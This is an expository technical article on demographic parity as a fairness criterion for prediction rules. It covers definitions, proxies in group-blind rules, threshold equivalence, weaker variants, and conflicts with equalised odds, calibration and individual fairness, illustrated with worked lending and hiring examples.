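# Demographic parity: what it requires of a prediction rule, why it is hard to handle, and which rules satisfy it

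## Prediction rules, groups and distributions of predictions

Demographic parity is a fairness requirement for prediction rules, the procedures that turn recorded facts about a person into a score or a decision. A rule satisfies it if its predictions have the same distribution in every group, where the groups are defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The condition is also called statistical parity or independence. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, list credit scoring, hiring, criminal justice and healthcare among the settings where such requirements matter most. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, suggest that no other fairness criterion has been studied as much, and attribute this to its simplicity. The condition is simple to state, but working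 out which rules satisfy it takes some probability theory, most of it elementary.

### The population and the rule

Three quantities describe each person. The features X are the information the decision-maker has on file, such as education, income or test results. The sensitive attribute S is the person's group. The outcome Y is what the decision-maker wants to predict, such as how well an applicant will do in a job. Capital letters stand for quantities that vary across the population, and small letters stand for particular values. A prediction rule is a function f, and f(x) is its prediction for a person with features x. The prediction can be a number on a scale (a score) or a yes or no (a decision).

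The theory assumes a probability distribution over the combinations of X, S and Y. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compares this distribution to a fixed table in which each row is a combination of values, weighted by how common it is. This is a simplification, because populations change and a prediction can alter the outcome it concerns, as when a school helps a student whom a model has marked as likely to drop out. The theory of demographic parity mostly ignores such changes and works with the fixed table.

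To compare rules one needs a measure of accuracy, and the usual one for scores is the mean squared error, E(Y − f(X))², where E means the average over the population. Take people who all have the same features x, and suppose that half of them end up with an outcome of 20 and half with 60. Their average is 40. Predicting 40 for all of them gives a squared error of 400, since everyone is off by 20. Predicting 50 gives errors of 30 and 10, and so a mean squared error of 500. The extra 100 is exactly the square of the distance between 50 and the average. This holds in general, because deviations from an average cancel out:

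E(Y − f(X))² = E(Y − η(X))² + E(η(X) − f(X))², where η(x) = E(Y | X = x).

The vertical bar means "given", so η(x) is the average outcome among people with features x. It is the best unconstrained prediction because the first term on the right is noise that no choice of f can reduce, and the second is zero only if f equals η. When a fairness constraint forces f away from η, the second term is the resulting loss of accuracy.

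"Best" here means best at reproducing Y as it was recorded. In an example from Divol and Gaucher, Y is a candidate's current market salary, and past bias may already have made salaries differ between groups. If so, the best unconstrained prediction will reproduce that bias.

### Four types of applicant

An employer, for example, wants to predict how applicants would score, out of 100, on a later assessment. The only recorded feature is each applicant's type, which is A, B, C or D. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and the best prediction depends on type alone. Type B applicants, for instance, average 60 in both groups.

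| Type | Best prediction | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 60 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 40 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 30 | 10% | 40% | 25% |

Suppose the employer uses the best unconstrained prediction, with type as the only input. The average prediction is 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 65 in group 1 and 0.1 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 45 in group 2. The rule does not use the group, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of types. Adding the group as an input would not make the predictions more accurate, because within a type, knowing the group adds no information about the outcome.

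### Describing the predictions in a group

An average is one number, and demographic parity concerns the whole distribution, that is, which predictions occur in a group and how often. One way to write a distribution down is the cumulative distribution function. For a value t, it gives the share of the group with a prediction of t or less:

F₁(t) = P(f(X) ≤ t | S = 1), and likewise F₂ for group 2.

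Under the unconstrained rule F₁(40) is 0.3, since 30 per cent of group 1 are of type C or D. F₂(40) is 0.7.

The quantile function Q takes a rank u between 0 and 1 and returns the score at that rank, which is the smallest t for which F(t) is at least u. When group 1 is ordered from lowest prediction to highest, the score is 30 up to rank 0.1, 40 up to 0.3, 60 up to 0.6, and 90 above that. In group 2 it is 30 up to rank 0.4, 40 up to 0.7, 60 up to 0.9, and 90 above that. The person in the middle of group 1 has a prediction of 60 and the person in the middle of group 2 has 40, while at rank 0.8 the scores are 90 and 60. Averaging Q over all ranks gives the mean predictions, 65 for group 1 and 45 for group 2. Statistical software often calls Q the percent point function, and NIST's *Related Distributions*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses the same name. Two distributions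 are the same exactly when their quantile functions agree, apart from possible differences at isolated ranks, so comparing groups rank by rank loses no information.

Ties complicate the comparison. A value v is an atom of the predictions if it has positive probability, P(f(X) = v) > 0. All four scores in the example are atoms. A continuous quantity has no atoms because it takes any exact value with probability zero, and its distribution is called non-atomic. In that case everyone has a different rank, and the ranks F(f(X)) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Atoms prevent this even spread. In the example, the type A applicants of group 1 fill all the ranks from 0.6 to 1, and nothing on file distinguishes them, so a rule that is a function of type and group has to give them all the same prediction. Only a randomised rule, which may draw the prediction by chance, could give them different ones.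 Many theorems about parity, including those of Wang and colleagues, therefore assume that the scores have no atoms.

Where does a distribution of predictions come from in the first place? Write μ₁ for the distribution of features in group 1 and μ₂ for that in group 2. Applying f moves the probability on each feature combination to the prediction which that combination receives, and where several combinations receive the same prediction their probabilities add up. The result is the pushforward of μ₁ by f, with the symbol f♯μ₁. For any set B of predictions,

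(f♯μ₁)(B) = μ₁({x : f(x) ∈ B}),

or in words: find all the features that lead to a prediction in B and add up how common they are. Suppose the employer replaces the scores with a decision and accepts everyone whose best prediction is 50 or more. Types A and B then land on "accept", so the pushforward puts 0.7 on acceptance in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Demographic parity is a comparison of these two pushforwards, f♯μ₁ and f♯μ₂. The feature distributions μ₁ and μ₂ themselves are facts about the applicants, which the employer cannot choose. The employer chooses only f.

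Independence is another way of putting the comparison. Two quantities are independent if learning one of them leaves the distribution of the other as it was. For predictions and groups this means

P(f(X) ∈ B and S = s) = P(f(X) ∈ B) × P(S = s) for every set B and every group s,

and the shorthand is f(X) ⊥ S. The unconstrained rule fails the test. Applicants who score 90 and belong to group 1 make up 20 per cent of the population, whereas independence would need 25 per cent times one half, or 12.5. The dependence runs in both directions. Somebody who learns that an applicant scored 90 should raise the probability that the applicant is in group 1 from 50 to 80 per cent.

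### Group-aware and group-blind rules

So far the rule has used type only. A group-aware rule also takes the sensitive attribute as an input, so it has the form f(x, s) and can give two people with identical features different predictions. A group-blind rule has the form f(x). In much of the technical literature, the two settings are called "awareness" and "unawareness", and using S as an input is often called disparate treatment, a term from US law. Divol and Gaucher give two reasons why a decision-maker may have to use a group-blind rule: the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may be missing at prediction time.

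A group-blind rule does not take the group as an input when it makes a prediction, but its designer can still use group information. The designer can study how features differ between groups, build the rule accordingly, and still end up with a function of x alone. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the lender Upstart, proposes a procedure that uses group labels during development to find and adjust features that reveal the group, and does not use the labels afterwards. If the features determine the group, a group-blind rule can do whatever a group-aware one can, so *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) treats the aware setting as the special case in which X already contains S.

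The best unconstrained prediction can also differ between the settings. With the group as an input, it is E(Y | X = x, S = s). Without the group, it is the average of those values, weighted by how likely each group is given the features. The two predictions coincide in the four-type example, but they would differ if type A applicants averaged 95 in group 1 and 70 in group 2. Since 80 per cent of type A applicants come from group 1, the best group-blind prediction would be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90, which is 5 too low for group 1 and 20 too high for group 2.

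A group-blind rule, which leaves S out of its inputs, can still violate demographic parity. It gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the distribution of its predictions in a group depends on how common each feature combination is there. When features correlate with S, those frequencies differ between groups, and in general the distributions of predictions do too. Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), called the underlying phenomenon redundant encoding, and Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), dismissed "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because of it.

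How much a feature gives away follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before seeing the feature by the strength of the evidence:

P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 2 | x) = (P(x | S = 1) / P(x | S = 2)) × (P(S = 1) / P(S = 2)).

Type A is four times as common in group 1 as in group 2, and the groups are equally large, so the odds that a type A applicant belongs to group 1 are 4 to 1. If group 1 made up only 3 per cent of applicants, the same evidence would give a probability of about 11 per cent. Sharma therefore argues that lenders should judge a feature by the strength of its evidence and not by the final probability. A fixed cut-off at 95 per cent would require evidence of 19 to 1 for a group that is half the population, but about 614 to 1 for a group that is 3 per cent, so it would miss revealing features in small groups.

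The features in real data often predict the protected attribute better than the four types do. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the protected attribute from the other features in several standard datasets. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult income data and 0.98 for race in a dataset on crime rates, but 0.69 for race in the COMPAS criminal-risk data and 0.68 in Folktables, a set of employment records. In the example here, type alone would give 0.75. Many features that each correlate only slightly with gender can together predict it well, as *Classification* explains with the case of a browsing history.

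Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of a course text, simulates 5,000 people, each with a group, a repayment ability, and a variable that correlates with both, much as a ZIP code might. The groups' average predictions differed by 0.105 under a model with all three inputs and by 0.147 under a model with only the ZIP-code-like variable. The chapter attributes the wider gap to removing the group column, but the second model also lacked repayment ability. Removing only the group column would have narrowed the gap in the best predictions without closing it, because in this simulation ability is unrelated to group and the ZIP-code-like variable only partly reveals group.

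Gaps of this kind also occur in trained models. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models that do not take the sensitive attribute as an input. The rate of positive decisions differed between groups by 40 percentage points on the Adult data and by 7 on Taiwanese credit data.

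## What demographic parity requires

### Decisions, scores and groups

When the prediction is a yes or no, demographic parity means equal acceptance rates. With 1 standing for "accept" and two groups, the condition is

P(f(X) = 1 | S = 1) = P(f(X) = 1 | S = 2).

Rejection rates then agree too. The employer's cut-off of 50, with rates of 70 and 30 per cent, fails by a wide margin.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that equal acceptance rates are equivalent to proportional representation among the successful applicants. If groups of N₁ and N₂ applicants have acceptance rates q₁ and q₂, group 1's share of the successful applicants is q₁N₁ / (q₁N₁ + q₂N₂). When q₁ = q₂, this reduces to N₁ / (N₁ + N₂), which is group 1's share of all applicants. Conversely, if group 1 has the same share of successful applicants as of all applicants, the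 rates must be equal. The benchmark is the pool of applicants, not the wider population. If women make up a fifth of applicants, a rule that satisfies parity accepts one woman for every four men, whatever the share of women in the country.

For scores, the whole distribution has to match:

P(f(X) ≤ t | S = 1) = P(f(X) ≤ t | S = 2) for every t.

In the notation introduced above, F₁ = F₂, or equivalently f♯μ₁ = f♯μ₂.

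Predictions can also be categories with no natural order. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives the example of an advertising network that sorts people into 66 market segments. A bank then uses each person's segment to choose which credit card to show them. Parity requires that the percentage of people assigned to any given segment be the same in every group.

With more than two groups, the condition has to hold for every pair. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) writes it for any set of predictions B and any two values s and s′ of the attribute:

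P(f(X) ∈ B | S = s) = P(f(X) ∈ B | S = s′).

To check demographic parity, it is enough to compare the distribution of predictions in each group with the distribution in the whole population. The choice of groups matters more than their number. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) let the sensitive attribute S combine several attributes, so that one group might be women over 40. Parity across such combined groups is stricter than parity for each attribute separately. Suppose that younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up a quarter of the applicants, and that a rule accepts all the younger women and all the older men, but only them. The rule accepts half of each sex and half of each age band, so it satisfies parity for both attributes separately. It does not satisfy parity across the four combined groups, because it accepts everyone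 in two of them and no one in the other two.

A continuous attribute, such as exact age, needs slightly different wording, because the probability of any one exact age is zero and there is no group of that age to compare. Independence still makes sense if a set C of values takes the place of the single group:

P(f(X) ∈ B and S ∈ C) = P(f(X) ∈ B) × P(S ∈ C) for all sets B and C.

This formula covers every earlier case as well.

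Zero correlation between the score and the protected attribute does not guarantee demographic parity. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and the score is the squared distance between a person's age and 45. The score falls with age up to 45 and then rises symmetrically, so its correlation with age is zero, although age completely determines it. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes a stricter measure, the maximal correlation, which is the largest possible correlation between any function of the score and any function of the attribute. Rényi proved in 1959 that it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In this example it is 1, because the score is a function of age.

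### Equal distributions mean equal rates at every threshold

Organisations often turn a score into a decision by accepting everyone above some threshold t. Two groups have the same distribution of scores exactly when they have the same acceptance rate at every t.

One direction is immediate. "The score is above t" is a statement about the score alone, so if the distributions agree, its probability agrees.

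Conversely, suppose the acceptance rates agree at every threshold. The acceptance rate in group s at threshold t is 1 − Fₛ(t), so F₁(t) = F₂(t) for every t. The probability of a score between a and b is F(b) − F(a), so the groups agree on every interval. Adding these probabilities extends the agreement to any set built from intervals, and a standard theorem of probability extends it to every set B in the definition. The result also holds if the rule accepts scores of t and above, because P(f(X) ≥ t) is the limit of P(f(X) > r) as r approaches t from below.

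The theorem applies to a threshold that is the same for everyone. If scores are uniform on 0 to 100 in both groups, thresholds of 50 for one group and 60 for the other give acceptance rates of 50 and 40 per cent. With these distributions, accepting the top tenth of all applicants gives equal rates as long as nobody ties at the cut-off, because it uses a common threshold.

If the groups' acceptance rates differ at a threshold t, they also differ at all thresholds slightly above t, because a small enough increase in t barely changes the share of each group above it. Jiang and colleagues can therefore use the average gap instead of checking every threshold. They draw the threshold uniformly at random from the range of the scores and show that the expected absolute gap in acceptance rates is zero if and only if the groups' score distributions are equal.

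In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) give a practical reason to require parity at every threshold. Decision-makers in hiring, admissions and lending often use tools that estimate a continuous quantity, such as the risk of default, and tend to resist tools that output a yes or no because these limit their autonomy. The people who build the score may then not know which threshold will be used. However, parity at every threshold is harder to enforce. The four-type example has only four scores, so checking three thresholds is enough, but a continuous score brings a separate constraint for each of uncountably many thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues call this the main obstacle, and their algorithm handles it by rounding scores to a grid.

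### Weaker versions

Much of the literature works with something less than equal distributions. The usual substitutes are equal averages,

E(f(X) | S = 1) = E(f(X) | S = 2),

and equal acceptance rates at one chosen threshold. Equal distributions imply both. Equal averages are usually placed at the bottom of the ladder because they constrain a single summary of the scores and guarantee nothing about any particular decision.

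Suppose scores are uniform on 0 to 100 in group 1 and uniform on 25 to 75 in group 2. Both groups average 50. The acceptance rates depend on the threshold:

| Accept scores above | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 100% |
| 30 | 70% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 30% | 10% |
| 80 | 20% | 0% |

A lender with a threshold of 50 satisfies parity in its decisions. If it keeps the same model but raises the threshold to 70, it accepts group 1 at three times the rate of group 2, and at 80 it accepts nobody from group 2. If it lowers the threshold to 30, it accepts group 2 at a higher rate than group 1. A threshold chosen at random would produce an average gap of 12.5 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates.

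Equal averages and equal rates at one threshold can't be ranked by strength, because neither implies the other. The uniform scores have equal averages but unequal rates above 70. Conversely, if half of group 1 scores 90 and half scores 40, while half of group 2 scores 60 and half scores 30, the rates above 50 are equal but the averages are 65 and 45.

All these distinctions disappear for yes/no predictions. The average of a variable that is 1 or 0 is the share of ones, which determines the entire distribution, so the weak and strong conditions are equivalent, as Charpentier points out.

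Some methods require zero correlation between the score and the group. With two groups, this is equivalent to requiring equal average scores. If group 1 is a share p of the population and the groups' average scores are m₁ and m₂, the covariance between the score and membership of group 1 is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂), which is zero only when the averages are equal.

A stronger requirement than equal averages is that the groups' predictions also have the same spread. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) studies linear models whose features are normally distributed within each group. In these models, the violation of parity splits exactly into the variation between groups in the average prediction and the variation in its standard deviation. In the uniform example, the averages are equal, so the whole violation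 comes from the standard deviations, which are about 28.9 and 14.4. For distributions in general, equal averages and standard deviations do not guarantee parity. If half of group 1 score 40 and half score 60, while three quarters of group 2 score 50, an eighth score 30 and an eighth score 70, both groups have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. But a rule that accepts scores above 55 accepts 50 per cent of group 1 and 12.5 per cent of group 2.

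Which version is appropriate depends on how people use the prediction. If one known threshold turns the score into a final decision and nobody sees the score itself, parity for the decision requires only equal acceptance rates at that threshold. Requiring equal distributions would constrain the score further without changing who gets accepted. With an insurance premium, the customer pays the predicted amount itself, so *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) defines a strong version alongside the weak one. If the uniform scores were premiums, customers in each group would pay 50 on average, but a quarter of group 1 would pay more than anyone in group 2.

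### Constants, functions of a score, and the missing outcome

A rule that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies every version of parity for every attribute. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) note this in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* before asking which other rules do. For any set B, the constant prediction is either in B for everyone or outside it for everyone, so the probability of falling in B is the same for every group. Accepting all applicants satisfies parity, as does accepting none or holding a lottery that ignores the features. So at least one rule always meets the requirement, though it may be a poor one. In the four-type example, the most accurate constant is the overall average of 55. Its mean squared error exceeds that of the best unconstrained prediction by 525, the average of 35², 5², 15² and 25².

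Parity also holds after any further processing of the score. Let f(X) be independent of S and let g be any function. The new prediction g(f(X)) lies in a set B exactly when f(X) lies in the set of scores that g sends into B. That event depends only on f(X), so it has the same probability in every group. An organisation can therefore rescale a parity-satisfying score, round it to letter grades, or accept only the people in the middle of the range without losing parity. The same argument applies to a representation, the machine-learning term for an intermediate set of numbers that a model computes from the features before it makes a prediction. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so does any prediction computed from it alone. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) accordingly treats parity in terms of the distance between groups'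 distributions of predictions or representations.

An employer who takes a score that satisfies parity and adds ten points for type A can break parity, because type A is four times as common in group 1. Even the average of two scores that satisfy parity can violate it. Decisions can also satisfy parity when the score behind them does not, as happens when the uniform scores are cut at 50.

The definition uses only f(X) and S, not the outcome Y. An auditor can therefore check parity on the day an organisation makes its predictions, years before anyone knows which borrowers will repay. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the open-source software library Fairlearn, shows that the library's parity function takes the true outcomes as an input, as its other fairness measures do, but ignores them.

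Demographic parity depends only on the distribution of scores within each group. Randomly shuffling a rule's scores within each group therefore leaves parity unaffected, although the scores no longer carry any information about individuals beyond their group. A perfectly accurate predictor can also violate parity. In an example from Charpentier, the outcome occurs for 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other, so predictions that were always right would have those same unequal rates.

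### How the definition developed

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, posed the problem of finding an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. They were concerned with defective training data. The labels might come from several sources with different criteria, or from a biased decision process, and a classifier trained on them would reproduce the unwanted dependence in its predictions. If the recorded outcomes are suspect in this way, it is less strange that the definition of demographic parity leaves them out.

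*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) extended demographic parity to randomised rules and any set of outcomes, and added a tolerance ε for small differences between groups. Exact parity is the case ε = 0. The paper proposed a different standard of fairness, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, and did not recommend demographic parity as a sufficient one.

Researchers later applied demographic parity to scores. According to Agarwal and colleagues, several papers between 2013 and 2018 imposed only a few constraints on real-valued predictions, such as a lack of correlation with the attribute. Two papers in 2019 focused on full independence. Agarwal and colleagues started from regression, the prediction of a number, and kept the existing name, statistical or demographic parity. Jiang and colleagues started from classification, where a model typically computes a probability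 and then applies a threshold. They kept "demographic parity" for the resulting decisions and called independence of the probability "strong demographic parity". Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, used "statistical parity" for full independence of a score, in a setting where the rule may not take the group as an input.

### One name for several conditions

The terminology is still not settled. Tierny and colleagues use "weak" for equal averages and "strong" for equal distributions, but Jiang and colleagues set out to strengthen a different condition, equal rates at one threshold. *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric* (2023) uses "demographic parity" for independence and calls equal averages "demographic parity in expectation". *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) defines the "demographic parity gap" as the difference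 between the groups' average predictions, which is zero for the uniform scores. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites Jiang and colleagues for demographic parity but states only the version for yes/no decisions.

Older synonyms for demographic parity add to the confusion. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* lists "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking". Fairlearn reports that some people also use "disparate impact", a legal term with a different meaning.

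Fairlearn's page defines demographic parity as equal selection rates for classifiers and as full independence for regression, and it suggests comparing average predictions as another way to think about the regression case. The library's function for the parity difference accepts only yes/no predictions and returns the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates. An analyst would have to choose a threshold before using it on the uniform scores. The function would return 0 for a threshold of 50 and 0.2 for a threshold of 70.

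## What matching distributions does and does not guarantee

The definition of demographic parity leaves out the outcome Y, so a rule can satisfy it whether or not it accepts suitable people. Other fairness criteria use the outcome, a measure of how similar two people are, or a causal model of how group membership affects the features. None of them is equivalent to parity in general, and some conflict with it.

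Suppose that 60 per cent of the loan applicants in group 1 would repay, and 30 per cent of those in group 2. Let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, and let f(X) be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 otherwise. The outcome rates, usually called base rates, are then p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. A perfect predictor's approval rates equal the outcome rates, so it violates parity whenever those rates differ between groups, as they do here.

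### How many errors parity forces

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on this conflict. Write eₛ for the error rate in group s, the share of the group for whom prediction and outcome differ. If a lender approves a share q of a group in which a share pₛ would repay, it must be wrong about at least |pₛ − q| of the group, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel in the totals but a difference in the totals needs mistakes to produce it:

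|pₛ − q| = |E(Y − f(X) | S = s)| ≤ E(|Y − f(X)| | S = s) = eₛ.

Parity makes q the same in both groups. Adding the two inequalities gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The last step uses the triangle inequality: the distance from p₁ to q plus the distance from q to p₂ is at least the distance from p₁ to p₂. With outcome rates of 60 and 30 per cent, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15 per cent or more. The table shows the fewest errors possible at several approval rates.

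| Approval rate in both groups | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50 |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30 |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 50 |

Any approval rate from 30 to 60 per cent can reach the minimum, but only if the lender knows who would repay. At 45 per cent, for example, the lender has to refuse 15 good borrowers out of every 100 applicants in group 1 and approve 15 future defaulters out of every 100 in group 2.

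The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If group 1 makes up 90 per cent of applicants, a lender that approves 60 per cent of each group could be wrong about 30 per cent of group 2 but only 3 per cent of all applicants.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, but it also does not measure how much error parity adds. A lender with ordinary data might already misjudge 20 per cent of each group without parity. Its error rates then sum to 40 points, and the bound does not show that parity would make its decisions any worse. The bound matters most where unconstrained predictions are already very accurate.

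### Equal error rates and calibration

The overall error rate lumps together two mistakes, refusing people who would repay and approving people who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a criterion that treats them separately. A rule satisfies equalised odds if

P(f(X) = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(f(X) = 1 | Y = y, S = 2) for y = 0 and y = 1.

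Among people who would repay, both groups have the same approval rate, and the same is true among people who would default. The perfect predictor meets both conditions because it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

Let a be the approval rate among repayers and b the approval rate among defaulters. Under equalised odds, a and b are the same in both groups, and group s has an overall approval rate of pₛa + (1 − pₛ)b. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

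q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(a − b).

Suppose 60 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 2 would repay a loan. A lender that approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in each group satisfies equalised odds, but it approves 56 per cent of group 1 and 38 per cent of group 2. Under equalised odds, the groups' approval rates can be equal only if their repayment rates are equal or the lender approves future defaulters as often as future repayers. In the second case, a lottery would do as well. Parity and equalised odds are therefore incompatible when the outcome has two values, the outcome rates differ between groups, and the decisions carry some information about the outcome.

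The restriction to two values is necessary. Suppose job performance can be low, medium or high, with shares of 40, 20 and 40 per cent in group 1 and 20, 60 and 20 per cent in group 2. An employer who accepts none of the low performers, half of the medium ones and all of the high ones accepts 50 per cent of each group. Both criteria hold even though the decisions are informative about performance.

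Parity is also compatible with weaker conditions on errors. One is the requirement for y = 1 alone, which Hardt and his co-authors call equal opportunity. A lender can approve 75 per cent of the repayers in each group and 45 per cent of each group overall, but it then approves no defaulters from group 1 and 32 per cent of those from group 2. Another is equal overall error rates, as in the 45 per cent row of the table, where the error rate is 15 per cent in both groups. That row is a counterexample to a passing remark by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), that equal overall error rates are inconsistent with parity when outcome rates differ.

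Calibration applies to scores that are meant as probabilities. A score is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = c, S = s) = c for every score c and every group s.

Of the applicants in either group with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70 per cent would repay. Averaging both sides over the scores in group s gives

pₛ = E(f(X) | S = s),

so a calibrated score has an average of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Parity requires equal averages. Both can hold only if p₁ = p₂, and even the weak version of parity, equal averages alone, is enough for the contradiction.

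Relaxing calibration does not help much. Suppose a score of c only has to correspond to the same repayment rate g(c) in both groups, even if g(c) differs from c. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, then g(f(X)) has the same average in both. That average is each group's outcome rate, so the two outcome rates must be equal. A yes/no rule can still meet the condition for one of its two decisions when the outcome rates differ. If a lender approves 30 per cent of each group, all of them repayers, approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. But 43 per cent of the people it refuses in group 1 would have repaid, compared with none of those it refuses in group 2.

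Calibration and equal error rates also conflict. Hedden describes the best-known case, the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that each score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved that a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome, unless the groups have equal outcome rates or the predictions are perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that calibration is compatible with only one constraint on error rates, such as equal false negative rates.

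### Bad selection under equal rates

Suppose the lender approves 30 per cent of each group. In group 1 it approves only people who will repay, and in group 2 only people who will default. The lender still satisfies parity, because the approval rates are equal.

Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this the self-fulfilling prophecy: a firm picks unqualified members of a group to justify turning the group away later. In a milder variant they mention, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out that the same pattern can arise without bad intent when there is little training data on one group, so that a model selects almost at random in that group and well in the other. The lender in the example violates equalised odds, since it approves half of the repayers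 in group 1 and none in group 2.

Not knowing a group's circumstances can cause similar harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's most talented go into finance. An organisation that seeks talent by selecting economics graduates can take equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in the minority. Group-blind rules are especially prone to this mistake because it comes from ignoring group membership.

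The third case concerns subsets. An advertiser shows an advertisement to both groups at equal rates, so exposure satisfies parity. But the advertiser chooses members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of the other who are very unlikely to. Clicks then come mostly from the first group, so the advertiser can use clicks to infer who belongs to it.

### Similar treatment for similar people

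The alternative that Dwork and colleagues proposed is individual fairness. It needs a distance d(x, x′) between people, from 0 to 1, that measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. Let M(x) be the distribution over decisions for a person with features x under a randomised rule. The rule is individually fair if

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people,

where D is the largest difference in the probability of any set of decisions. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 can have acceptance probabilities of 60 and 70 per cent, but not of 60 and 75. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator, and they acknowledge that justifying any particular distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

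An individually fair rule can violate parity. In the example with four types of applicant, let the distance between two types be the difference between their best predictions, divided by 100. Suppose the employer gives each applicant a percentage chance of acceptance equal to their best prediction. Type A applicants then have a 90 per cent chance and type B applicants a 60 per cent chance. These chances differ by 0.3, which is the distance between the two types and so the most that individual fairness allows. The acceptance rates are 65 per cent in group 1 and 45 per cent in group 2.

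No individually fair rule could produce a larger gap here. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest violation of parity such a rule can produce equals the Wasserstein distance between the two groups, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one group's distribution of features into the other's. In the example, this distance is 0.2. If similar people are equally common in both groups, the distance is close to zero, so an individually fair rule nearly satisfies parity.

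When the groups are far apart, requiring both parity and individual fairness can leave very little choice. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the population, with almost all its members in a low-credit class that is about half minority and half majority. Parity requires that the minority see a good loan offer as often as the majority does. Individual fairness requires that majority members of the low-credit class get the same treatment as its minority members. Together, these conditions force the lender to give practically everyone the same chance of each offer. But under individual fairness without parity, a hostile lender could show the low-credit class an offensive advertisement and so drive away about 90 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority. Their compromise is to keep parity, to require similar treatment for similar people within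 each group, and to relax that requirement between groups.

### The case against parity when outcomes differ

These examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness. Whether it is necessary is a separate question, and the usual argument that it is not comes from the perfect predictor:

1. A predictor that is right about everyone does not discriminate.
2. When outcome rates differ between groups, that predictor violates parity.
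3. If a predictor that does not discriminate can violate a requirement, the requirement is not a necessary condition of fairness.

It follows that parity is not necessary. Hardt, Price and Srebro state the first premise in terms of loan defaults, arguing that the ideal predictor can hardly be discriminatory because it represents what actually happens. They add that giving up this predictor can greatly reduce accuracy, a practical objection that would hold even if the first premise were false.

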